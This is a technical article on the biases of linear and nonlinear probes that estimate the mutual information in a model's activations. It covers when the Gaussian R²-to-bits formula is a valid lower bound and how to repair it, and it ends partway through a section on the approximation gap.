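# Linear and nonlinear estimates of the information in a model's representations: their biases, and when a linear estimate is a lower bound

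## Information, activations and the two kinds of probe

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to learn what those activations reveal about some quantity. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, use probes to test whether a language model encodes the date of an event, or whether an image model encodes which colour belongs to which shape. A probe's raw result is a prediction error. To compare errors across different quantities, researchers often convert them into bits of mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much one variable reveals about another. One common conversion starts from a linear regression and another from a small neural network, and the two can give quite different estimates for the same activations.

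### Representations, targets and probes

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activations. The representation Z is the vector of activations at one chosen layer and one position in the input. Z is a random variable because it varies from input to input. The target Y is the quantity of interest.

In a typical study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran 28,389 New York Times headlines through the Llama-2 language models and saved the activations at the last token (word fragment) of each headline, at every layer. Each saved vector had between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates, depending on the model. They trained a probe to predict the target, the headline's publication date, from the vector. The activations are called "frozen" because the models' weights stayed fixed throughout. If the probe predicts dates well for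 headlines it did not train on, the activations must carry information about the date.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as Gurnee and Tegmark note, and an unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is missing. According to *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), a low score "establishes poor accessibility under that probe family". This matters in practice because the geometry of real activations varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many quantities that researchers have found along straight directions in activation space, including sentiment and latitude, but also days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged in a spiral.

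### Entropy, mutual information and R²

The entropy of Y is the average surprise at its value, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, $H(Y|Z)$, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. If Y is a fair coin flip and Z is a record of it that is right 90% of the time, $H(Y|Z)$ is 0.469 bits. Mutual information is $I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z)$, which is 0.531 bits in this example. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that probing should estimate mutual information.

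The true conditional probabilities $p(y|z)$ are unknown, so a probe approximates them with $q(y|z)$. Its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(y|z)$ over real pairs. In the coin example, a probe that assigns the recorded result a probability of 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.522 bits, and one that assigns it 99% has 0.677 bits. Both exceed the conditional entropy of 0.469 bits, because cross-entropy equals conditional entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is never negative. Subtracting each cross-entropy from H(Y), which is 1 bit, gives information estimates of 0.478 and 0.323 bits, both below the true 0.531. The next section proves the general bound.

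For a continuous Y, densities and integrals replace probabilities and sums. A Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, or 2.05 bits at variance 1. This "differential" entropy depends on the units of Y and can be negative, so it means little alone, but the units cancel in the difference. Let Z be Gaussian with variance 1, and let Y be Z plus independent Gaussian noise, also with variance 1. Y has an entropy of 2.55 bits, knowing Z brings that down to 2.05, and the mutual information is 0.5 bits. (With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

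R² is the share of Y's variance that a prediction $\hat Y$ accounts for: $R^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat Y)^2]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. In the Gaussian example, the best prediction of Y is Z itself. Its error has variance 1 and Y has variance 2, so R² is 0.5. No predictor that uses Z, linear or nonlinear, can have an R² higher than $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y|Z)]/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a raw R² has no fixed meaning by itself, and so judges probe scores against a ceiling, calculated by replacing Z in this expression with the model's full input.

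When Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, R² fixes the mutual information exactly, through the Gaussian formula:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$$

The Gaussian formula gives 0.5 bits for an R² of 0.5, 1 bit for 0.75 and 2 bits for 0.94. Each further bit requires cutting the unexplained variance by a factor of four. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, use the version for several targets, which adds one such term per pair of correlated directions. Their linear estimate matched the true value on Gaussian data but failed once they cubed one of the variables, although cubing is reversible and so leaves the mutual information unchanged.

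### The ridge procedure

A ridge probe is a linear regression from Z to Y with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty is needed because activations have thousands of coordinates, and an unpenalised regression will use them to fit noise.

1. Stack the training activations into a matrix A, one row per example, and the targets into Y. (Centre both, or fit an intercept.)
2. For a given penalty λ, compute the weights in closed form: $\hat W = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$.
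3. Choose λ by its error on data outside the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark used leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies the same method to twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000.
4. Compute R² on test data that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Convert it to bits with the Gaussian formula.

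On the headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe of the smallest Llama-2 model reached a test R² of 0.564, or 0.60 bits by the formula. A probe that does worse on test data than always guessing the mean has a negative R², and so gives a negative number of bits.

### The MLP procedure

An MLP ("multilayer perceptron") probe is a small neural network, usually with one or two hidden layers. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and sets the negative ones to zero, which allows the network to compute nonlinear functions. The last layer uses a softmax function to turn its outputs into a probability for each possible value of Y. With enough hidden units, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, though training is not guaranteed to find that approximation.

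1. Estimate H(Y) from the frequencies of the target's values.
2. Train the probe on frozen activations to minimise cross-entropy.
3. Track the cross-entropy on validation data and stop when it no longer falls ("early stopping"). Choose the size of the network by the same measure.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on untouched test data.
5. Subtract it from H(Y).

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks of varying depth and width for each estimate and kept the one with the best validation score. For English parts of speech, the target's entropy was 3.61 bits and the test cross-entropy from BERT, an older language model, was 0.23 bits, so the estimated information is 3.38 bits. *InfoTaxa* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and Petersson, 2026) uses the same method to measure how many bits an image embedding holds about an insect's species. It adds a correction to step 1 because small samples make entropy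 look too low.

When the target Y is continuous, the researcher can either cut its range into bins and treat each bin as a class, or have the network output the parameters of a density, such as a mean and a variance. Binning discards some detail, so information about the binned target can never exceed information about Y itself.

### Two differences, not one

The gap between the linear and nonlinear estimates is not necessarily the amount of information that Z holds in nonlinear form, because the procedures usually differ in more than the shape of the function (linear or nonlinear). They usually also differ in the noise distribution, which is the assumed distribution of Y around the probe's prediction.

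This second choice is easy to miss because ridge regression has no explicit noise model. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) states that least squares without a penalty is the maximum-likelihood fit of a model in which Y is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. The Gaussian formula then scores the fit as if that noise model were true. A softmax over classes or bins does not have this restriction, so it can predict a distribution with two separate peaks when the data have them.

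The Gaussian formula can greatly underestimate mutual information even when the best prediction of Y is linear. This happens if we change the noise in the earlier Gaussian example so that it is close to +1 or −1 with equal probability, with a Gaussian spread of standard deviation 0.1 around each value. The best prediction of Y is still Z, R² is still 0.50, and the formula still gives 0.50 bits. But the true mutual information is now about 2.8 bits, entirely because of the shape of the noise: knowing Z confines Y to two narrow bands instead of a broad bell curve. An MLP probe with narrow bins and plenty of data would come close to 2.8 bits.

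In an idealised case, a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with no noise. Z then identifies the day, and the mutual information is $\log_2 7$, or 2.81 bits. A ridge regression onto the day's number, 1 to 7, reaches an R² of 0.66, which converts to 0.79 bits. An MLP with a softmax over the seven days can reach 2.81 bits, but so can a softmax probe with no hidden layer, because a straight line can separate any one of the points from the other six. A researcher who compared only the ridge regression and the MLP would wrongly attribute the two-bit difference to the hidden layer.

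So a fair test of nonlinearity changes only the shape of the probe's function and keeps everything else, including the loss, the same. Linear probes are commonly trained with cross-entropy. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026), for example, uses one to estimate how much a speech model's features reveal about phonemes. In *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) trained a linear probe and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units on a frozen speech model, using the same loss and the same 76 words as classes, and the linear estimate was lower. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also scored linear, quadratic and deep probes by cross-entropy. They concluded that an image model's summary vector encodes which features belong to the same object in largely quadratic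 form. In these comparisons, the gap between the linear and nonlinear estimates reflects the shape of the function, plus any effect of limited data and imperfect training.

### Neural critics

A third common estimator, the neural critic, is a network that takes a pair (y, z) and outputs a score T, rather than predicting Y. Training raises T on matched pairs and lowers it on randomly re-paired ones. In the version called MINE, the estimate in nats is the average of T over matched pairs minus the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ over re-paired ones. This estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information if the averages are exact, but it can if they are taken over a finite sample, and *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) warns that it can keep growing as the critic overfits. A related estimator, InfoNCE, has the critic pick the right partner out of a batch, and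 its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size (7 bits for a batch of 128). Critics can also be unstable. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026) ran the same critic on a protein model's representations on two different machines, with identical code, data and random seed, and got −0.064 on one and 0.623 on the other. Mutual information is never negative, so only the second run detected any, though this is a single case that they offer as a caution.

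### When the numbers disagree

Gaps between ridge and MLP probes run in both directions in published work. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted an MLP with 256 hidden units to the same headline activations and scored it by R², like the linear probe. With the Gaussian formula applied to both, their results for publication dates look like this:

| Model | Linear R² | MLP R² | Linear, bits | MLP, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
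| Llama-2-7b | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The MLP does better only in the middle row, and it does much worse in the first, although a network of this kind can approximate a linear function almost perfectly. These gaps are much smaller than those in the constructed examples above, where the same R² of 0.50 corresponded to a true value of 0.5 bits in one case and 2.8 in the other. Suppose a ridge probe gives 0.6 bits on some set of activations and an MLP probe gives 2, or the reverse. What does the researcher know about the true mutual information?

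## When a linear estimate is a lower bound on mutual information

If a linear and a nonlinear probe both give valid lower bounds, and the larger is 2 bits, then the mutual information is at least 2 bits, regardless of which probe gave the larger bound. The other probe assigned worse probabilities to Y, which is not evidence against the 2-bit bound. Held-out cross-entropy gives a lower bound under fairly mild conditions for both kinds of probe. The Gaussian formula needs a further condition on the distribution of the target or of the probe's output. Without it, a ridge probe can give an estimate of 3.3 bits for a target whose entropy is 1 bit.

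### The variational lower bound

Take any predictor q that, for each activation vector z, assigns probabilities $q(y|z)$ that sum to 1 over the values of Y. Its expected cross-entropy splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y|Z)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(Y|Z)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Y|Z)}{q(Y|Z)}\right]$$

These are the conditional entropy $H(Y|Z)$ and the penalty for wrong probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\|q)$ averaged over z. To see that the penalty cannot be negative, fix z and use the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive x:

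$$\sum_y p(y|z)\ln\frac{q(y|z)}{p(y|z)} \le \sum_y p(y|z)\left(\frac{q(y|z)}{p(y|z)} - 1\right) = \sum_y q(y|z) - \sum_y p(y|z) \le 0$$

The left-hand side is minus the divergence, so the divergence is zero or more. Subtracting the expected cross-entropy from H(Y) then gives

$$H(Y) - \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y|Z)] = I(Y;Z) - \mathbb{E}_Z[D(p\|q)] \le I(Y;Z)$$

This is the variational lower bound, so called because one can vary q to raise it. Barber and Agakov proposed it in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) as a practical tool for designing noisy channels that transmit as much information as possible. The bound equals the mutual information only if q matches the true conditional probabilities almost everywhere, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows in its proof. In the earlier coin example, the probe with an estimate of 0.478 bits has an average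 divergence of 0.053 bits, and the two add up to the true mutual information, 0.531 bits.

The argument holds for any form of q, including a softmax probe with no hidden layer, an MLP, and a ridge regression with Gaussian noise around its predictions. Choi and colleagues also treat fine-tuning as probing, with the network's later layers and a classifier on top trained together as a larger q. A badly fitted probe has a larger divergence and so gives a lower estimate. The estimate can even be negative, in which case it is still a valid lower bound but is uninformative.

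The lower bound does not limit how large the mutual information could be. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) pairs it with an upper bound, but that bound contains the true joint density of the two variables, which is unknown for real activations. The estimate can also fall short because the probe's output loses information about Y that Z holds, before the output is converted to probabilities. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) therefore splits the inequality into two steps. Cross-entropy gives a lower bound on the information the output holds about Y, and the output cannot hold more of that information than Z does. A ridge probe's output is a single weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, so its estimate is a lower bound on the information that one number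 holds about Y.

### What the bound assumes

The estimate is H(Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy, so overestimating H(Y) inflates it by the same amount. Suppose Y takes one of its two values 90% of the time and Z is pure noise. A probe that learns only these frequencies has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits. A researcher who assumes H(Y) is 1 bit because there are two classes would then estimate that the activations contain 0.531 bits of information about Y, when they contain none. Subtracting the probe's cross-entropy from that of a baseline predictor that ignores Z can cause the same error, because the baseline's cross-entropy is H(Y) plus a divergence.

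For this reason, *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) presents the bound as a usable estimate only when the entropy of the target is known. Sometimes the entropy is known by design, as in one of Barber and Agakov's examples, where M mobile phones each send one random bit to a base station and the entropy is M bits. With ordinary labels, H(Y) is estimated from label frequencies. Small samples tend to make this estimate too low, which makes the bound more conservative. The entropy of a continuous target is harder to estimate, and the error can go either way. H(Y) must also describe the same population as the test examples. If the training set has balanced classes and the test set does not, the entropy of the training labels is the wrong one to use.

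The inequality also requires a predictor that does not depend on the test data. A probe that had memorised the test labels would assign each a probability of 1, so its cross-entropy would be zero and the estimate would equal H(Y), whatever the activations were. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (2016), which deals with decoding stimuli from brain recordings, requires separate training and test sets because testing on the training data badly biases the error rate. Choosing the ridge penalty, network size or best layer by test score is a milder version of the same mistake. Overfitting to the training data does not invalidate the bound, because it raises the held-out cross-entropy.

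If fragments of the same document appear in both the training and test sets, the probe has in effect seen part of the test data, and the bound can fail. If each document is entirely in one set, the average cross-entropy still has the right expectation, but the usual error bar is too narrow because it treats tokens from the same document as independent. With 10,000 tokens from 100 documents, the effective sample size could be as low as 100, and the true standard error could be up to ten times the usual estimate.

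The estimate needs an error bar because the bound concerns an expectation, whereas a researcher has one average over one test set. In the coin example, where the record is 90% reliable, a probe with exactly the right probabilities would lose 0.15 bits on each correct record and 3.32 bits on each wrong one, so the loss would have a standard deviation of 0.95 bits per flip. On 100 test flips, the standard error would be 0.095 bits. The estimate would equal the true 0.531 bits on average, but it would be higher in nearly half of such test sets. A one-sided 95% lower limit, 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, would typically be about 0.37 bits. With 10,000 flips, it would be about 0.52 bits.

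That calculation assumes the average loss is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few confident mistakes dominate the total. A bootstrap (recomputing the estimate on many resamples of the test set) relies less on this assumption, and resampling whole documents also accounts for the dependence.

### The Gaussian formula and the term it leaves out

To apply the bound to a ridge probe, give the probe a noise model. Let $q(y|z)$ be a Gaussian density with its centre at the prediction $\hat y(z)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected cross-entropy is

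$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat Y)^2]}{2\sigma^2}\log_2 e$$

The value of $\sigma^2$ that makes this smallest is the mean squared error itself, and the cross-entropy is then $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-\hat Y)^2])$.

Now for H(Y). A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so the entropy of Y is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\mathrm{Var}(Y))$ minus some shortfall that is never negative. Call this shortfall the non-Gaussianity J(Y). Subtracting the cross-entropy from the entropy, and using the definition of R², gives

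$$I(Y;Z) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-R^2) - J(Y)$$

The derivation does not assume that the errors are Gaussian, that their spread is constant or that Y depends linearly on Z. If any of these is false, the divergence grows and the bound gets looser, as in the earlier example with two-band noise. In *Variational Information Maximization in Gaussian Channels*, Agakov and Barber (2004) also stress that, with their linear Gaussian decoder, maximising the bound is closely related to minimising the squared reconstruction error and requires no assumption about the source distribution.

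But their objective can drop the entropy of the source as a constant, because they only want to know which channel is best. A researcher who wants a number of bits cannot. The Gaussian formula on its own, without J(Y), amounts to replacing H(Y) by the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance. This is the mistake of overstating the entropy again, and J(Y) is the exact size of the overstatement. Putting the terms together,

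$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-R^2) = I(Y;Z) + J(Y) - \mathbb{E}_Z[D(p\|q)]$$

So the formula overestimates the mutual information whenever J(Y) is larger than the divergence, by at most J(Y). If Y is Gaussian, J(Y) is zero, so the formula is a lower bound.

(Strictly, a researcher who computes R² on the test set has let the test set choose the noise variance. For roughly Gaussian errors this adds about 0.7/n bits on average, where n is the number of test examples, so it hardly matters with a thousand of them.)

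J does not depend on the units of Y or on its variance, only on the shape of the distribution. For a uniform target of width w, the entropy is $\log_2 w$ and the variance is $w^2/12$, so $J = \frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e/12)$, or 0.25 bits. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, it is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\pi/e)$, or 0.10 bits. The same calculation for other shapes gives:

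| Distribution of Y | J(Y), bits |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 |
| Laplace | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 0.60 |
| Lognormal (the logarithm of Y has variance 1) | 1.11 |
| Any discrete distribution | infinite |

For many continuous targets, the correction is modest but not negligible. For example, if the dates of Gurnee and Tegmark's headlines were spread evenly over the period, the lower bound for the smallest Llama-2 model would be 0.35 bits rather than the linear probe's 0.60. The true mutual information could be far higher than either figure.

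The formula overstates the mutual information by the full J only in the worst case. If Z is a uniform Y plus a tiny amount of independent Gaussian noise, the excess is nearly 0.25 bits. It shrinks towards zero as the noise increases. In a system of this kind, it would be well below 0.25 bits at the R² values of 0.5 to 0.75 found for the headlines.

### 3.3 bits about a one-bit variable

For a discrete target the correction is infinite, because the formula treats Y as continuous and a discrete variable has no density. The estimate can then be far too high. For example, suppose Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z is Y plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Z reveals Y almost perfectly, so the mutual information is almost exactly 1 bit. The best linear prediction of Y has an R² of 1/1.01, or about 0.990, and the Gaussian formula gives 3.33 bits.

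| Noise standard deviation | R² | Gaussian formula, bits | True information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 3.33 | 1.00 |

The formula's overestimate can grow without limit, because each further tenfold cut in the noise adds another 3.3 bits to the estimate without increasing the true mutual information. Overfitting does not cause this error, since the figures are exact and assume unlimited data.

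Rate–distortion theory, which studies how many bits it takes to describe a variable to a given accuracy, explains the gap. Describing a Gaussian variable to within a mean squared error of 1% of its variance takes at least 3.3 bits, so any Z that predicts it that accurately must hold at least that much information about it. *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) notes that the correlation bound for a Gaussian variable is equivalent to this result. A coin flip can be described with no error in one bit, but the formula gives the number of bits the accuracy would require if Y were Gaussian.

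A researcher can sometimes catch the problem by comparing the result with the entropy of the target. For k equally likely values, the entropy is $\log_2 k$ bits, and the formula exceeds it when R² is above $1 - 1/k^2$, which is 0.75 for a balanced yes-or-no feature. Below that threshold, the result can still be wrong, but this check won't show it. If we code the coin and its 90% reliable record as +1 and −1, their correlation is 0.8, and the formula gives 0.74 bits, while the true value is 0.531. For a pair of two-valued variables, *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information* (2013) derives the correct bound, $1 - H_2\left(\frac{1+r}{2}\right)$ bits, where r is their covariance and $H_2(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This bound never exceeds 1 bit, and for r = 0.8 it equals the true value of 0.531.

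### The claim that covariance is enough

In *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004), Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger introduced an estimator based on nearest-neighbour distances that became very widely used. In the appendix, they also gave a supposed proof, which stood for some years, that the Gaussian has the lowest mutual information among all joint distributions with a given covariance matrix. If this were true, the Gaussian formula would be a lower bound for any Y and Z, with no J to subtract.

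The claim does not follow from the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy for its covariance. Replacing a distribution with a Gaussian of the same covariance raises both the entropy of Y and the limit on the conditional entropy, so their difference can rise or fall.

Kraskov and colleagues sketched a proof with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints. They found that only a Gaussian satisfies the resulting equations and concluded that it must be the minimum. They also used the result as an "exact inequality" for judging estimates. For one pair of genes, it implied that the mutual information was more than 1.1 nats. An earlier estimate of about 0.9 nats, made by another method, violated the inequality, as did their own estimate of about 0.7 nats, made by averaging over 50 neighbours.

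Grassberger himself corrected the claim six years later in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010). The solution of the equations is in general a saddle point, not a minimum, so some small changes to the distribution raise the mutual information and others lower it. The paper's counterexample is a mixture in which both variables equal 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, and otherwise are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the data collapse onto two points and the correlation approaches 1. But the variables are independent within each part of the mixture, so one gives information about the other only through which part the pair came from. The mutual information therefore cannot exceed the entropy of that choice, which goes to zero with ε.

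With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the correlation is 0.99 and the Gaussian formula gives 2.8 bits, but the true mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. Foster and Grassberger think this is unlikely in real applications "except for outliers", but a probing dataset may contain outliers. If 1% of inputs have both an extreme target value and an unusual activation, they can account for nearly all of the variance and the R².

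Any useful bound based on correlation therefore has to account for how each variable is distributed on its own. Reversibly rescaling or bending either variable can change their correlation, even though it doesn't change their mutual information.

### One Gaussian variable is enough

Bowsher and Voliotis (2014), in *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error*, prove that the Gaussian formula is a lower bound on the mutual information if either variable is Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the other, and extend this to vectors. They credit an outline of the proof for single variables to Mitra and Stark (2000), in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications*.

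For a probe, the proof is short. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can turn the prediction round and predict the probe's output $\hat Y$ from Y. Let ρ be the correlation between them. The best linear prediction of $\hat Y$ from Y has an R² of ρ², the same as in the other direction, so the bound from before gives

$$I(Y;Z) \ge I(Y;\hat Y) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2) - J(\hat Y) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-R^2) - J(\hat Y)$$

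The first step holds because computing $\hat Y$ from Z cannot add information. The last holds because the probe's R² is at most ρ², the R² it would have if its predictions were rescaled and shifted optimally. If Z is jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of its coordinates is Gaussian, then a linear probe's output is also Gaussian, so $J(\hat Y)$ is zero. In general, the Gaussian formula overstates the mutual information by at most the smaller of J(Y) and $J(\hat Y)$.

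The bound holds, for example, when Z is a standard Gaussian variable and Y is its sign. As in the 3.3-bit example, Y is a fair coin, J(Y) is infinite, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The correlation between Z and its sign is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, so R² is 0.64 and the formula gives 0.73 bits, which is a valid lower bound. The two examples differ only in the activations. In the 3.3-bit example, Z has two narrow peaks and a non-Gaussianity of 2.33 bits, and subtracting that from the estimate of 3.33 bits leaves exactly the true 1 bit.

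When the activations are Gaussian, the Gaussian formula is guaranteed to give a lower bound only for linear probes. In the sign example, an MLP regression could learn the sign function, which would push R² towards 1 and the formula's estimate towards infinity. This can happen because the MLP's output is not Gaussian even though its input is. So when a researcher applies the formula to both a ridge probe and an MLP regression on the same activations and target, the ridge estimate can be a guaranteed lower bound while the MLP estimate is not.

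A histogram of the probe's outputs on held-out data can show whether real activations are Gaussian enough, because only the probe's weighted sum needs to be Gaussian, not the whole activation vector. A sum over thousands of coordinates may well look Gaussian when the probe predicts poorly. But an accurate probe's outputs have nearly the same distribution as the target, so if the target is far from Gaussian, the outputs will be too when R² is high, which is also when the formula's error can be largest.

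Experimenters who control one of the variables can make it Gaussian. Communications engineers can do this because they choose the signal that goes into the fibre. Neuroscientists were early users of the same idea. To measure how much information a neuron's spikes carry about a stimulus, they reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes with a linear filter and convert the reconstruction error into bits, frequency by frequency. Bowsher and Voliotis trace a related bound, stated without proof, to a 1993 paper by Rieke, Warland and Bialek. Here the stimulus is Y, and the experimenter can draw it from a Gaussian distribution. Someone who probes a language model for dates or latitudes can't choose the target's distribution.

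### Repairs

When neither variable is Gaussian, a researcher can often make the target approximately Gaussian by transforming it, because applying a strictly increasing function to a continuous Y doesn't change the mutual information. The researcher sorts the n training values, replaces the kth smallest with the (k − ½)/n quantile of a standard Gaussian, and converts the test values with the same mapping. They then fit the ridge probe to the transformed target and apply the Gaussian formula, with J now close to zero.

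*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astrophysics paper, tests a related procedure that transforms both variables to Gaussian form and then applies the formula. On 1,000 samples from a two-variable lognormal distribution, the average error was about a fifth of the estimate's standard deviation, compared with about twice the standard deviation without preprocessing. This test favours the procedure because the logarithms of such data are jointly Gaussian, which makes the formula exact.

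Transforming a variable to make it Gaussian can turn a linear relationship into a nonlinear one. Bowsher and Voliotis simulated a variable with two peaks that passes through a linear channel with Gaussian noise. After the transformation, its relationship with the channel's output was S-shaped. The bound based on linear correlation was still valid, but it was well below the bound based on a smoothing spline. They used the lower confidence limit of each bound as a floor for a nearest-neighbour estimate that was much too low at high information. With 25 or 50 samples, the spline floor substantially reduced the error, but the linear floor made no difference.

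Foster and Grassberger prefer ranks. Replace each value of Y by its position in the sorted list, do the same for the other variable, which in probing would be the probe's held-out prediction, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's correlation). Both variables now have uniform distributions, and for this case Foster and Grassberger calculate numerically the lowest mutual information compatible with each correlation. With their values in bits, and the cruder approach of applying the Gaussian formula to the same correlation and subtracting the uniform distribution's J of 0.25:

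| Spearman correlation | Gaussian formula | Formula minus J | Foster and Grassberger's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.87 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 0.97 | 2.09 | 1.84 | 1.93 |

At moderate correlations, their rank-based bound is only slightly below the value from the Gaussian formula. Using ranks also reduces the effect of outliers. They tested the bound on gene pairs that include one important cancer gene, using data on the activity of 12,600 genes in 336 conditions. Most nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information were at or above the bound. A few fell below it, mostly at small correlations, which they attribute to errors in the estimator. They suggest using such violations as a test, because an estimate below a valid bound is as unacceptable as a negative one.

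Subtracting J directly requires no transformation, but it does require an estimate of the entropy of Y. Because Y is a single variable, its entropy is much easier to estimate than its mutual information with a vector of thousands of coordinates. One method, which Kraskov and colleagues review, uses the average logarithm of the gaps between neighbouring sorted values of Y. Overestimating J only loosens the lower bound, but underestimating it can make the bound invalid, so the confidence interval should include the uncertainty in J.

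Some targets are technically discrete but have many evenly spaced values, such as a date counted in days. The researcher can add to each value a random number drawn uniformly from half a step below zero to half a step above. Rounding recovers the original value, so the mutual information stays the same, but the target now has a density and a finite J. This gives a valid lower bound even in the ±1 example. With the noise added, the target is uniform between −2 and 2, R² drops from 0.99 to 0.74, and the formula minus J gives 0.72 bits instead of 3.33.

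For a target with only a few values, it makes more sense to replace R² with a logistic regression, which is a linear probe that outputs class probabilities. The cross-entropy bound then applies directly, with no J, and the expected estimate cannot exceed H(Y). In the ±1 example, the true log-odds of Y are exactly 200 times Z, so a logistic regression has the right form and reaches the full 1 bit. It also does better than ridge in the sign example. As its weight grows, its probabilities approach 0 and 1 on the correct sides and the estimate rises towards 1 bit, whereas ridge stops at 0.73. Barber and Agakov used linear logistic decoders for their mobile phones, and found that setting the weights by optimising the bound guaranteed more bits than setting them by inverting the mixing of the signals.

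When a paper reports only a classifier's accuracy, Fano's inequality still gives a lower bound. With an error rate $e$ over $k$ classes, the mutual information is at least $H(Y) - H_2(e) - e\log_2(k-1)$. For example, if a probe names the day of the week correctly 90% of the time and all seven days are equally common, the representation contains at least 2.08 of the possible 2.81 bits about the day, and may or may not contain the rest. Accuracy leaves out which mistakes the probe made and how confident it was, and *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* warns that bounds from Fano's inequality can be vast underestimates.

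## What a linear estimator misses even with unlimited data

More data brings a linear probe closer to the best linear predictor, but if that predictor is a poor match for how Y depends on Z, the estimate stays far too low however large the dataset, even when it is a valid lower bound. This shortfall is called the approximation gap. It can range from zero to all of the mutual information, and replacing the linear regression with a neural one does not always reduce it.

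### The approximation gap

Every kind of probe can represent only a certain family of predictors. A ridge probe with a Gaussian noise model, for example, can represent only Gaussians whose centre is a linear function of z and whose variance is the same for every z. The variational bound falls short of the mutual information by the average divergence between the true conditional distribution p and the probe's q, so the approximation gap is the smallest such divergence in the family:

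$$\text{gap} = \min_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_Z[D(p\|q)]$$

With unlimited data, ridge regression reaches this minimum. (The penalty does not prevent it. For a fixed λ, the matrix $A^\top A$ grows in proportion to the number of examples, so λ becomes negligible beside it.)

For the ridge probe we can also work out where the gap comes from. Let $v(z)$ be the variance of Y at a given z, $\bar v$ its average over z, and $s^2$ the mean squared error of the best linear prediction. The probe's cross-entropy is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e s^2)$. The entropy of Y at a given z is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,v(z))$ minus $J(z)$, the non-Gaussianity of Y at that z. Averaging the entropy over z and subtracting it from the cross-entropy gives

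$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{s^2}{\bar v}}_{\text{curve}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 \bar v - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 v(Z)]\right)}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[J(Z)]}_{\text{shape}}$$

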